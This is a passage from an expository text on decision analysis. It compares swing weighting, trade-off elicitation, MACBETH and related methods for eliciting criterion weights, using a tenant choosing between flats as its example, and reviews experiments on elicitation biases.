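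If only two or three concerns interact, it may be easier to combine them into one criterion, as Lopes and colleagues did with the number and severity of injuries. The managers can then score the combined levels in one matrix. The rest of the model can stay additive if the combined criterion does not interact with the others.

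## Swing weighting, trade-off elicitation and MACBETH compared in theory

Swing weighting and trade-off elicitation produce weights for the same additive model as MACBETH, and both can use the same neutral and good levels. In swing weighting the person gives numbers, in trade-off elicitation they give the level at which two options become equally good, and in MACBETH they give verbal judgements. We can compare the methods by assuming that the weights from the tenant's matrix (40.7 per cent for rent, 33.3 for commute, 14.8 for area and 11.1 for noise) are the tenant's true weights, and working out what answers the tenant would have to give for the other two methods to produce them.

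### Swing weighting

Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards set out swing weighting in a textbook of 1986. Morton calls questions about swings the most popular way to weight criteria in an additive model. The interview begins much as in MACBETH:

1. The tenant imagines the neutral flat and ranks the four improvements.
2. The interviewer gives the most valued improvement, the cut in rent, 100 points.
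3. The tenant says how many points each other improvement deserves by comparison. An improvement worth half as much as the cut in rent gets 50.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total.

If fᵢ is the number given to criterion *i*, the weight is

wᵢ = fᵢ / Σfⱼ.

The tenant would answer 82 for the shorter commute, 36 for the extra space and 27 for quiet. With the 100 for rent, the total is 245. Dividing each score by this total gives weights of 40.8 per cent for rent, 33.5 for commute, 14.7 for space and 11.0 for quiet. These differ slightly from the target only because the tenant answered in whole points. The formula works because a swing profile's value is proportional to its criterion's weight.

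The calculation never uses the value of an intermediate level, such as a rent of 1,000 euros, so an analyst can find the weights before knowing the shape of any value function. To save time, the interviewers in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) used the swing weights to identify the most important attributes and asked about the shape of the value functions only for those.

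That application also answers the criticism by de Almeida, Frej and colleagues (2023), in *A summary on FITradeoff method with methodological and practical developments*, that the swing procedure considers only linear value functions. Some simplified versions do assume linear functions, but the formula doesn't require them.

The best argument for swing weighting is that it is short and easy to follow. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) chose it over MACBETH and trade-offs mainly because it needs few pairwise comparisons and non-experts can see how it works, though it considered all three methods equally sound technically. The tenant gives three numbers and can check the weights on paper. The tenant can also easily see how far an answer could be wrong before the decision changes. If the other answers stay the same, Flat B beats Flat A if the shorter commute gets more than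 68 points.

Few people would give an answer as exact as 82. The tenant would more likely say 80, 35 and 25, which gives weights of 41.7, 33.3, 14.6 and 10.4 per cent and leaves Flat B ahead by 5.7 points instead of 5.6. Rounding does no harm here, but a bad misjudgement could, and the basic procedure cannot detect one because any three positive numbers in the right order produce a set of weights.

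The analyst has to add the checks. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, quote a question from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa that could be used as one, in which the person chooses between improving one group of criteria and improving another. The tenant's points imply that a short commute and a quiet street (109 together) outweigh the lower rent (100), and the tenant can confirm or deny this without giving any more numbers. The "balance beam" method relies mostly on such comparisons and requires only a few numbers at the end.

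Parnell and Trainor, who taught at the US Military Academy, report a more stubborn problem with their students, who would say they understood swing weights and then go back to weighting by importance. Their remedy is a grid with the importance of a criterion along the top and its range of variation down the side. The group places each criterion in a cell, and weights must decrease from the corner where both are high to the corner where both are low. The grid reminds people of the range and records their reasons. But it brings back importance as a separate quantity, which the group has to define for the decision at hand. Defining it took three experienced analysts several hours in a study of which US Army bases to close or realign.

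*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, raises the further objection that the imagined options usually used in swing weighting are unnatural, because they put every attribute but one in its worst state. It uses a generalisation of swing weighting that avoids these extreme combinations and yields a set of possible weights instead of a single answer. MACBETH uses imagined options of the same kind, so the objection applies to it as well. In either method, using neutral levels instead of worst levels makes the options less extreme.

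### Trade-off elicitation

Keeney and Raiffa described trade-off elicitation in a 1976 book. In this method, the interviewer changes one flat until the tenant finds the two equally good. The tenant never says how much better one flat is than another.

The tenant prefers the rent flat (900 euros, 45 minutes) to the commute flat (1,200 euros, 20 minutes). The interviewer raises the rent of the first flat step by step. At some rent *x* the two flats are equally good, and so

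w(rent) × v(x) = w(commute) × 100,

where v(x) is the value of *x* on the rent criterion. All the other criteria are at their neutral levels and add nothing to either side. For the tenant, the balance comes at 955 euros, which makes the good commute worth 245 euros a month. If value is linear in rent, 955 euros has a value of 81.7, so the weight of commute is 0.817 times the weight of rent. The same question about area and quiet gives the rest.

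| Improvement | Rent that makes the two flats equally good | Monthly worth | Value of that rent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | – | 300 euros | 100 | 40.8% |
| Commute | 955 euros | 245 euros | 81.7 | 33.3% |
| Area | 1,091 euros | 109 euros | 36.3 | 14.8% |
| Quiet | 1,118 euros | 82 euros | 27.3 | 11.1% |

The weights in the last column are the values divided by their total, as in swing weighting.

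*Implicit and hybrid methods for attribute weighting in multi-attribute decision-making* (Pena, Nápoles and Salgueiro, 2021) gives a more general equation in which both levels can be intermediate. If level *x* on criterion *j* is as good as level *y* on criterion *i*, then wᵢ = wⱼ × vⱼ(x)/vᵢ(y). The interviewer can therefore avoid the extremes of the scales, or repeat a comparison at another level to check it. In the version the paper describes, people rank the criteria using lotteries. The tenant would consider a gamble between a flat that is good on everything and the neutral flat, and say what chance of getting the first makes the gamble as attractive as the rent flat for certain. The answer also depends on the tenant's attitude to risk, which is irrelevant to choosing between flats whose features are known.

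Both equations contain value functions, so the analyst needs these before calculating any weights. In Morton's example, a house buyer finds 500 square feet at £180,000 as good as 700 square feet at £220,000, where prices run from £220,000 (the worst) to £120,000 (the best). If value fell linearly with price, £180,000 would have a value of 40, and size would have 0.4 times the weight of cost. But this buyer cares more about savings at the expensive end, so £180,000 has a value of 50 on the buyer's curve. The correct ratio is therefore 0.5, which matches the buyer's answer to the swing question.

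The method needs a criterion that the interviewer can adjust smoothly, and rent is ideal. Noise has only two levels, "street audible" and "quiet", so the interviewer cannot adjust it this way. If the tenant had valued the improvement in noise most, the interviewer would have had to make the other flat better instead, perhaps by lowering its rent below 900 euros.

The tenant can also use trade-offs to choose a flat without calculating weights. In the even swaps method, which *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) summarises, the person changes an option on one criterion and offsets this with an equally valued change on another. The tenant could start with Flat A, which costs 975 euros a month, and give it Flat B's commute, raising the rent by 245 euros to compensate. Taking away the quiet street lowers the rent by 82 euros, and adding five square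 metres raises it by 27. The resulting flat costs 1,165 euros, is as attractive as Flat A and matches Flat B in everything except rent. Flat B costs 1,125 euros, so it is the better choice by 40 euros a month.

Figures like this are a strong argument for trade-off elicitation. People understand 40 euros a month more easily than 5.6 points of overall value, and they can compare each trade-off with what they would pay.

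The usual reply is that hardly anyone knows that 955 euros, rather than 940 or 970, makes two flats equally good. De Almeida and colleagues call the demand for exact indifference a critical disadvantage, and *A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* cites experiments that found inconsistent answers. The interviewer can make the task easier by asking only which flat the person prefers and halving the remaining range after each answer. Five choices narrow a range of 300 euros to less than 10. Three improvements therefore take 15 choices, and the last ones in each series are hard because the flats are almost equally good.

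Three indifference points, like three swing numbers, cannot contradict each other, but an extra question can check them for consistency. If value is linear in commuting time, the tenant's answers imply that a flat 34 minutes from work with 50 square metres is as good as one 45 minutes away with 70.

### Whether preferences are enough

Trade-off questions have a theoretical advantage for anyone who shares Machina's doubts about comparing the sizes of improvements. To answer "Would you rather pay 950 euros and travel 45 minutes, or pay 1,200 and travel 20?", a person only has to state a preference, while swing weighting and MACBETH both rely on differences of attractiveness, and therefore on difference independence.

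The advantage is easy to lose, though. Suppose the analyst finds the value function for rent by bisection, asking which rent lies halfway in value between 1,200 and 900 euros. To answer, the tenant must judge differences of attractiveness between rents. The weights depend on the answer through v(x), so the method no longer relies on choices alone.

To keep them out, the analyst has to build the value functions from trade-offs too. For example, the interviewer could ask how much more rent the tenant would pay for a commute that is ten minutes shorter, starting from different rents. If the answer is 98 euros whether the rent starts at 900 or 1,050, then the increases from 900 to 998 and from 1,050 to 1,148 matter equally to the tenant. Enough such answers would establish that value is linear in rent. This approach requires only mutual preferential independence, but it takes many more questions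 and analysts hardly ever use it. Most users of trade-off elicitation therefore probably make the same assumption as users of swing weighting.

A tenant willing to answer both kinds of question can use one to check the other. Suppose the tenant gives the shorter commute 82 points but finds the two flats equally good at 1,000 euros instead of 955. On a linear scale, 1,000 euros has a value of only 67. Either one of the answers is wrong or the tenant's value for rent is not linear. An analyst who had asked only one kind of question would not have noticed the inconsistency.

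### MACBETH as "qualitative swing weighting"

Bana e Costa calls the answers in a MACBETH weighting matrix "qualitative swing judgements" and contrasts them with numerical techniques such as swing weighting. As the label suggests, the tenant judges the same things in MACBETH as in swing weighting, but in words instead of numbers. Both methods use the same profiles, additive model and definition of a weight, and the last column of the matrix covers exactly the improvements that would receive points in a swing interview.

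In swing weighting, comparisons with the neutral flat are enough to determine the weights. In MACBETH, these comparisons constrain the weights very little, and most of the information comes from comparing the swing profiles with each other, which swing weighting never requires.

The methods also differ in the amount of information. The tenant's points of 100, 82, 36 and 27 imply a size for all ten differences in the matrix.

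| Category in the tenant's matrix | Differences in swing points |
|---|---|
| Very weak | 9 |
| Weak | 18, 27, 36 |
| Moderate | 46, 55 |
| Strong | 64, 73 |
| Very strong | 82 |
| Extreme | 100 |

Every difference in a higher category is larger than every difference in a lower one, so anyone who knows the points and how the tenant uses the words can fill in the whole matrix. Nobody can work out the exact points from the matrix, because many sets of points fit the same ten words. The analyst therefore learns more from three numbers than from ten words, provided that the tenant means the numbers.

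| | Swing weighting | Trade-off elicitation | MACBETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person gives | a number | a point of indifference | a word, or a range of words |
| Answers for four criteria, after the ranking | 3 | 3, each of which may take several choices | 4 to 10 |
| Answers for ten criteria | 9 | 9 | 10 to 55 |
| Value functions needed first | no | yes | no |
| Differences of attractiveness must be meaningful | yes | only if the value functions rely on them | yes |
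| Contradictions can appear | only with extra questions | only with extra questions | once the answers go beyond the minimum |
| Result | one set of weights | one set of weights | a proposed set, and ranges for the scores |

The case for MACBETH rests mainly on that proviso. A tenant who says "82" may be unsure whether the right number is 70 or 90, but the formula uses 82 anyway. A tenant who answers "very strong" claims no more than they know. The program also finds contradictions in the answers and shows how far the weights can vary while still fitting them.

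Defenders of swing weighting can reply that MACBETH also produces precise numbers, which depend partly on its conventions and which the tenant has to review anyway. Imprecision can also be expressed without words. De Almeida and colleagues list several methods that accept partial information, including a version of swing weighting that uses intervals. If the tenant gave the commute 75 to 90 points, the extra space 30 to 40 and quiet 20 to 30, Flat B would beat Flat A for every combination of points in those ranges, whereas the ten verbal answers leave a small chance that Flat A would win.

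The methods seem to me fairly evenly matched in theory. The choice between them depends on the empirical question of whether people who hesitate to give a number can still give ranges or words that reflect their preferences.

### FITradeoff

The Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff method, or FITradeoff, uses the questions of trade-off elicitation without searching for indifference. The analyst first establishes the value functions, which may be linear or curved, and the person ranks the improvements. The program then asks only which of two imagined options is better. One has an intermediate level on some criterion, the other has the best level on the next criterion in the ranking, and both are at the worst level on every other criterion.

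Each answer gives an inequality. Suppose a rent of 975 euros has a value of 75, and the tenant prefers the good commute at 1,200 euros to a 45-minute commute at 975 euros. Then the weight of commute must be more than 0.75 times that of rent. After every answer, the program checks for each real option whether any admissible weights would make it at least as good as all the others. If none would, it drops the option. De Almeida and colleagues say the process ends when one option is left or the person is satisfied with those that remain.

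Three such choices would be enough to decide between Flat A and Flat B. Here, the neutral level replaces the worst level, and value is linear on each criterion. R, C, A and Q are the weights of rent, commute, area and quiet.

| The tenant prefers | to | Condition | Flat B's lowest possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ranking only) | | R > C > A > Q | −50 points |
| 20-minute commute | rent of 975 euros | C > 0.75R | −9.6 points |
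| 32.5-minute commute | 70 square metres | A < 0.5C | −1.3 points |
| 68 square metres | quiet street | Q < 0.9A | +0.3 points |

After the third choice, Flat B scores highest whatever the exact weights are. The full MACBETH matrix left this slightly open, and the tenant has settled it without giving any numbers, verbal judgements or points of indifference. The example is somewhat favourable to the method because I picked these levels knowing the tenant's weights, and less well-chosen questions would take longer.

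Stopping early also has a disadvantage, because the answers narrow the weights only as far as the present list of flats requires, and a new flat may mean more questions. That is no trouble for a tenant, but it would not have worked for the Portuguese ministry that had to publish its weights before it received any bids. There is also little protection against mistakes. If every new question about a pair of criteria falls within the range that the earlier answers left open, no answer can contradict another, and a single wrong choice permanently excludes the true weights. The software lets people compare whole options directly, which could expose such a mistake.

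FITradeoff finds the weights without asking about differences of attractiveness, but like ordinary trade-off elicitation, it relies on value functions. If those functions came from bisection, which does compare such differences, the claim that FITradeoff needs only preferences is true only of the weighting stage.

### The deck-of-cards method

The deck-of-cards method lets people express differences by counting. The tenant would lay five cards in a row, one for each imagined flat from neutral to rent, and put blank cards between neighbours to show how much they differ in attractiveness. Equally attractive flats share a position. Neighbours with no blank card between them differ by one unit, the smallest difference, and each blank card adds another unit.

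With the weights above, the tenant would put two blank cards between the neutral and quiet flats, none between quiet and area, four between area and commute, and one between commute and rent. The gaps are then 3, 1, 5 and 2 units. If the neutral flat is worth 0 and the rent flat 100, one unit is 100/11, or about 9.1 points. The quiet, area and commute flats get 27.3, 36.4 and 81.8 points, and dividing each flat's points by the total gives the same weights as before.

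Earlier versions of the deck of cards method for weighting left out the neutral option, so the cards showed only how far apart the weights were. To fix the zero, the person also had to say how many times larger the highest weight was than the lowest. The tenant's answer would be 11/3, or about 3.7. Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2020) acknowledge in *Pairwise comparison tables within the deck of cards method* that this question is generally difficult, and they accept several values or a range.

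Their own contribution is to ask about flats that are not neighbours, as MACBETH does. The counts must then agree exactly. If *e* is the number of blank cards between two positions, any three positions p, k and q in order must satisfy

e(p,q) = e(p,k) + e(k,q) + 1.

If there are four cards between area and commute and one between commute and rent, there must be six between area and rent. A tenant who says five has contradicted the other answers, whereas "strong" in a MACBETH matrix could cover both five and six. Five flats give ten such equations. If some of them do not hold, an optimisation programme finds the smallest number of entries to change. People can also give ranges or leave entries blank.

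The cards let a person see the whole scale on the table and move parts of it around. But the person still has to choose a number of blank cards, and someone who cannot say whether the commute deserves 82 points may have just as much trouble deciding between four cards and five. I think the method is closer in difficulty to swing weighting than to MACBETH.

### Ratios in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

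Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, introduced in the 1970s, also lets people answer in words, but each word stands for a fixed ratio: "moderate" means 3 times as much, "strong" 5, "very strong" 7 and "extreme" 9. The weights, called priorities, come from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which combines each direct comparison with indirect ones through other elements. Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008), in *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method*, object that the priorities can reverse the order of the person's own answers. In one of their examples, the first element "strongly" dominates the fourth and the fourth "very strongly" dominates the fifth, yet the priorities make the first ratio 4.2 and the second only 3.7. Other priorities would have kept all the answers in order, but the table still passed the method's consistency test. Korhonen (2008), in *Setting "Condition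 of Order Preservation" Requirements for the Priority Vector*, replies that the indirect comparisons are evidence too. Averaging them with the direct answers gives ratios of 4.19 and 3.26, in the same order as the priorities. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, add that the order always survives when the ratios are fully consistent and that nobody should impose it when they are not. They also point out, correctly, that MACBETH's own solution is not unique. In simulations by Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019), in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, tables that passed Saaty's consistency threshold kept about 90 per cent of the stated preferences in order and about 96 per cent of the comparisons between their strengths. These are shares of individual conditions, so a large table could pass the test and still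 break several. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation*, propose choosing the priorities that break the fewest conditions. Korhonen's averaging makes sense if each answer is a rough measurement of a ratio the person has in mind, but if the person stands by the answers as given, it is hard to justify overruling one when some set of weights would satisfy them all.

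## Experiments on how people answer weighting questions

In almost every real decision, nobody knows the true weights to check people's answers against. Researchers instead test whether people accept a method's results, or whether the weights change when someone alters a detail that shouldn't matter. Few of these experiments include MACBETH.

### Choosing a coffee shop

Ishizaka and Siraj invited staff and students at a British university to rank five coffee shops on campus. Of the 145 people who finished, mostly undergraduates, 50 used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, 50 used SMART (here, direct ratings from 0 to 100) and 45 used MACBETH, each with commercial software.

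Participants ranked the shops unaided, answered the software's questions, saw the ranking it produced and then gave a final ranking. The experimenters tossed a coin to pick either the initial ranking or the software's, drew three of the five shops at random, and gave the participant a 10-pound voucher for whichever of the three was highest in that ranking. Participants who preferred another voucher could offer up to a pound to exchange it.

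| Share of participants | Analytic Hierarchy Process | MACBETH | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ranking closer to the software's than to their initial one | 48% | 44% | 56% |
| Final ranking closer to their initial one | 26% | 29% | 24% |
| Agreed with the software's ranking | 70% | 69% | 72% |
| Found the software helpful for ranking | 82% | 58% | 82% |
| Found the software easy to use | 88% | 40% | 74% |

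Ishizaka and Siraj count a tool as helpful if its ranking was at least as close to a person's final ranking as their initial ranking was. They exclude people whose initial, tool and final rankings were identical. By this measure, MACBETH helped 25 people and did not help 13. They report this result as significant in a two-sided test (p = 0.036), but 0.036 is the one-sided p-value, and the two-sided value is 0.073. The three tools did not differ significantly from one another.

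People may also shift their own rankings towards any ranking a computer shows them. Ishizaka and Siraj suggest testing this with software that produces random rankings. Until someone does, the changes in ranking are weak evidence that any of the three tools improved the decision.

MACBETH did less well on ease of use, since 22 of its users disagreed that the software was easy and 18 agreed. By comparison, 44 of 50 users found the Analytic Hierarchy Process easy. The amount of work probably isn't the whole reason for the difference, because a full set of comparisons is about as long in both methods. But MACBETH's users also had to remove every contradiction from their answers. The interfaces differed too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a method from that of its software.

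### The weights in the coffee-shop experiment

The average weights differed far more between the tools than the changes of ranking did.

| Criterion | Analytic Hierarchy Process | MACBETH | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 18.5% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| Product quality | 25.8% | 19.6% | 20.5% |
| Atmosphere | 11.4% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Waiting time | 13.8% | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Space available | 12.2% | 7.9% | 15.9% |
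| Range of products | 18.3% | 9.6% | 16.2% |

Each person used only one tool, so these are differences between groups. The groups were similar in age and background, and Ishizaka and Siraj attribute the difference to MACBETH's answer scale.

Another possible explanation is that M-MACBETH showed the criteria in the order in which Ishizaka and Siraj list them, and some participants left them that way. The table keeps this order, and MACBETH's weights decrease down the list except for the last two. A random order would match the list this closely less than 1 per cent of the time, and the weights from the other two tools don't follow it. The linear programme may also have affected the weights, because it gives a score of 0 to whatever is ranked last. If people compared only the criteria, with no neutral profile below them, the least important one would get no weight and the rest would get too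 much.

Although the weights differed, the shops' average scores did not differ significantly between the tools, and the same shop came first most often in all three groups.

The more serious problem for MACBETH is that participants probably didn't answer the weighting questions its developers recommend. Ishizaka and Siraj say that participants compared the criteria pair by pair, and mention no neutral or good level for any criterion. Apparently nobody had to compare a shop two minutes away with one that was ten minutes away but had better coffee. Participants were therefore probably judging the importance of the criteria in the abstract, so the experiment tested MACBETH's words, its software and its consistency requirement.

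The experimenters left out price because the university set the same prices in every shop, so price could not affect the choice. Even so, 24 participants suggested that it could have been a criterion, which shows how naturally people think in terms of importance.

### People who prefer numbers and people who prefer words

MACBETH's low ratings for ease might partly reflect who took part. Fasolo and Bana e Costa (2014), in *Tailoring value elicitation to decision makers' numeracy and fluency*, compared MACBETH with direct rating. They found that people with higher numeracy, the ability to use numerical principles, found it easier to express values in numbers, while people with higher fluency, the ability to express themselves in words, found MACBETH easier.

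The summary of the experiment describes judgements of value and doesn't mention criterion weights, so the result supports verbal scoring of options more directly than verbal weighting. Swing profiles are harder to compare than two levels on one criterion. A tenant who readily calls a cut in rent "strong" may still struggle to compare a cheap flat with a quiet one. Finding the task easy also doesn't show that people answered well, since they can feel comfortable giving poor answers.

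Still, people's satisfaction with a method may partly indicate how well they use it. Wachowicz, Roszkowska and Filipowicz-Chomko (2024), in *Decision-makers' behavioral characteristics and multiple criteria decision-aiding*, ran an online experiment with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, SMART and TOPSIS, but not MACBETH. They found a strong link between using the methods coherently and thinking well of them. Preferences among the methods also varied with people's experience and decision-making style.

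Even when the answers are verbal, the profiles being compared contain numbers. In the flat example, the tenant sees figures in euros, minutes and square metres, but noise is described only as "street audible" or "quiet". Chang et al. (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, describe a "quantification fixation", in which people rely more on the features of a choice that are given as numbers, because numbers are easier to compare. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How numbers drive behavioral decision making*, the effect appeared across 21 experiments with 23,000 participants. It was stronger in people who were comfortable with numbers.

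If this also applies to weighting, the tenant might undervalue quiet in a MACBETH interview just as in a swing interview. An experimenter could test this by describing noise in decibels to half the participants.

### Starting numbers and round numbers

By the early 1990s several experiments, including one by Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt in 1991, had found that methods supposed to measure the same thing gave different weights. Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998) summarises a series of experiments, most of them with Raimo Hämäläinen, on why this happens. One, conducted over the internet, compared direct weighting, SMART, swing weighting, trade-off elicitation and the Analytic Hierarchy Process.

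Pöyhönen concludes that much of the divergence comes from the numbers each method leads people to use. In this experiment's version of SMART, people give 10 points to the least important criterion and work upwards, while in swing weighting they work downwards from 100. People like multiples of ten and move away from the starting number in fairly even steps. In Pöyhönen's illustration, someone who uses 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART may use 70, 80, 90 and 100 for the same criteria in swing weighting.

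| | Points in SMART | Weight | Points in swing weighting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 70 | 50.0% | 100 | 29.4% |
| Commute | 40 | 28.6% | 90 | 26.5% |
| Floor area | 20 | 14.3% | 80 | 23.5% |
| Noise | 10 | 7.1% | 70 | 20.6% |

The rankings are identical, but Flat A and Flat B tie with the SMART weights, while Flat A leads by 2.9 points with the swing weights. The formulas use the ratio of 70 to 100, although the person may have meant little more than "last" and "first".

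More than twenty years later, an experiment on choosing a means of transport produced the same pattern. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) found that students' weights for the least important criteria were lower under SMART than under swing weighting, while their weights for the most important criteria were higher. They describe this as anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust too little.

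That comparison alone can't show which set of weights is closer to the truth. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, had earlier given students a task with known correct answers. Both methods gave too much weight to the less important criteria and too little to the more important ones. However, the students estimated from graphs, so part of the error may have come from reading them.

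The 2022 experiment also tested the best-worst method, in which people compare the most important criterion with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important one. This method produced more unequal weights than SMART or swing weighting. Rezaei and colleagues take this as a sign of less bias. That is reasonable if the earlier result also holds for the transport decision, but a method can make weights too unequal.

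People may have habits with words similar to their habit of choosing round numbers, which should not affect MACBETH because it never asks for numbers. Suppose a tenant works down the last column of the matrix one category at a time, calling the four improvements "extreme", "very strong", "strong" and "moderate". If the comparisons between the swing profiles follow the same even steps, the basic scores are 6, 5, 4 and 3, with weights of 33, 28, 22 and 17 per cent. The matrix is consistent, and no one could tell from it that the tenant had only a ranking in mind.

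None of these experiments tested for this habit. A researcher could test for it by giving people one set of improvements with nearly equal values and another with very unequal values, then checking whether they use the words in the same even steps for both.

### The pull towards equal weights

People also tend to give different criteria the same weight. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan studied this tendency in five methods, including swing weighting and the Analytic Hierarchy Process but not MACBETH (*Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, 2021).

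MACBETH leaves less room for nearly equal weights because of its conventions. If the tenant ranks four improvements without ties, the programme must separate successive scores by at least one point. The weights are most even when the tenant judges every difference between swing profiles "very weak" and every difference from the neutral profile "extreme". The scores are then 11, 10, 9 and 8, which give weights of 28.9, 26.3, 23.7 and 21.1 per cent.

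This helps a tenant whose preferences are unequal but who would have given every improvement similar points. It distorts the weights for a tenant who only slightly prefers each improvement to the next and would have given them 100, 98, 96 and 94 points. That tenant's weights should be between 24 and 26 per cent, but MACBETH spreads them too far apart. The tenant could correct this when reviewing the scale, or judge the improvements equally attractive.

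### What people mean by "strong"

When a method assigns fixed numbers to words, it matters a great deal whether people understand the words that way. Pöyhönen's internet experiment compared the usual ratios of the Analytic Hierarchy Process with a "balanced" scale, which uses smaller numbers for the middle categories to spread the possible weights more evenly.

| Expression | Usual ratio | How often people chose it | Balanced ratio | How often people chose it |
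|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally important | 1 | 7% | 1 | 6% |
| Slightly more important | 3 | 19% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Strongly more important | 5 | 22% | 2.33 | 18% |
| Very strongly more important | 7 | 13% | 4 | 19% |
| Extremely more important | 9 | 6% | 9 | 7% |

The remaining answers fell between these expressions. With only two criteria, "strongly more important" gives the more important one a weight of 83 per cent on the usual scale and 70 per cent on the balanced scale. If people had matched the words to ratios in their heads, halving the number assigned to "strongly" should have changed their choice of words considerably. It changed only a little, mostly through more frequent use of "very strongly", and Pöyhönen concludes that people generally fail to understand the relation between the words and the numbers.

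A separate experiment by Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Ahti Salo found that the same verbal expression meant different things to different people, and that its meaning also depended on which options or criteria a person was comparing.

One tenant might use "strong" for every difference above 20 points and another only for differences above 60. This should do no harm in a MACBETH interview with one person, because each person's answers set their own category boundaries. That is a clear advantage over a fixed scale, but it is weaker when a group fills in a single matrix, since two members can agree on "strong" and have quite different sizes in mind.

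A word whose meaning changes during the interview is harder to deal with. The tenant might call the extra space "weak" when comparing it with the neutral flat and then, after thinking about the large cut in rent, call a slightly bigger difference "very weak". MACBETH would treat the smaller difference as the larger one, and the consistency test would detect this only if the two answers also conflicted with others.

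To test this, an experimenter could obtain both a full matrix and a set of carefully checked trade-offs from the same people. If the trade-offs put some "moderate" differences above "strong" ones, that would contradict the linear programme's assumption that any "strong" difference is larger than any "moderate" one. The experiments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process give a reason to worry about this, but they don't show how often it would happen in MACBETH, where the questions are about differences instead of ratios.

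### Ranges

MACBETH describes actual levels in each question, which should in principle make people less likely to ignore a criterion's range, but this may not be enough. In the internet experiment, people compared criteria in the Analytic Hierarchy Process using otherwise identical questions, but only some of them saw the ranges. The weights of those who saw the ranges and those who did not did not clearly differ. Pöyhönen thinks the experiment's design partly explains this, so the result is not decisive. It is still a reason for caution about MACBETH, whose questions also compare criteria in pairs.

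Even a tenant who responds perfectly to the ranges can't express every change with only seven verbal answers to choose from. Suppose the "good" level of floor area falls from 70 to 68 square metres. If value is linear in area, and the true scores were originally 11, 9, 4 and 3, the improvement in area is now worth 3.6 points instead of 4. With the boundaries from the original matrix, all ten verbal answers stay the same, so the programme leaves the weight of area at 14.8 per cent when it should fall to 13.5.

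An error of this size will rarely matter, and the tenant could correct it when reviewing the scores. Larger changes should alter some of the verbal judgements if people notice them, but none of these experiments has tested whether people do so in MACBETH. A simple test would be to have two groups judge the same flats with different good levels of rent, then compare the value of one euro implied by each group's weights.

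### Splitting a criterion

A criterion tends to gain weight when an analyst divides it into parts, although the division should not affect its weight. In one of Pöyhönen's comparisons, an objective received about half the weight on average when people judged it directly against another one, but its four parts together received 64 per cent.

Individual answers varied considerably around the averages. One person in that group gave the objective nearly the same weight both ways, 77 per cent directly and 79 per cent through its parts. Pöyhönen found that other people's weights did change, but that splitting a criterion could either lower or raise its weight.

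The same habit of giving evenly spaced numbers is part of the explanation. Suppose a tenant gives 100, 90, 80 and 70 swing points to rent, commute, area and quiet, so that area has a weight of 23.5 per cent. If the analyst then splits area into living-room space and bedroom space, and the tenant again goes down in tens, the two parts get 80 and 70 points out of a new total of 400, and area's combined weight rises to 37.5 per cent.

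MACBETH's questions might help a little, because the tenant would have to imagine a flat with only ten extra square metres in the living room and say how much better it was. A careful tenant would see that this is a smaller improvement than twenty extra square metres. But the linear programme can produce a splitting effect even if the tenant makes no mistakes.

This example treats the tenant's basic scores of 11, 9, 4 and 3 as the true values and splits the extra space into two equal parts worth 2 points each. If the tenant keeps using the words in the same way, they would judge each part "very weakly" less attractive than quiet and "weakly" better than neutral. They would judge the commute flat "strongly" better than either part, and the rent flat "very strongly" better. With these answers, the programme no longer proposes 11 for rent.

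| | Before splitting | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 11 points, 40.7% | 9 points, 39.1% |
| Commute | 9 points, 33.3% | 7 points, 30.4% |
| Floor area | 4 points, 14.8% | 2 + 2 points, 17.4% |
| Noise | 3 points, 11.1% | 3 points, 13.0% |

The scores for rent and commute fall because the old area flat, which had separated them from the rest, is no longer in the matrix. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen found a similar problem in methods that calculate weights from a ranking alone, where splitting a criterion distorts the weights even for a perfectly consistent person. MACBETH uses more information than a ranking, so the effect is probably smaller, but verbal questions may not prevent it. A facilitator can check for it by asking about the whole criterion as well as its parts.

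### The reference criterion in trade-offs

Trade-off elicitation avoids starting numbers such as 10 and 100, but a recent experiment suggests it has its own bias. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked people in six European countries to choose a flat based on rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. They recruited 440 people online and kept the answers of 336.

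The participants first ranked the three improvements. They then found levels at which two imagined flats were equally good. From these levels, Sun and colleagues calculated two sets of weights, one from comparisons with the most valued criterion and the other from comparisons with the least valued one. If people answered consistently, the two sets would be the same.

| Average weight | Most valued criterion | Middle criterion | Least valued criterion |
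|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the most valued | 59.2% | 27.2% | 13.5% |
| Compared with the least valued | 55.3% | 33.1% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. They were modest on average, but one person's weight for the middle criterion changed by about 66 percentage points.

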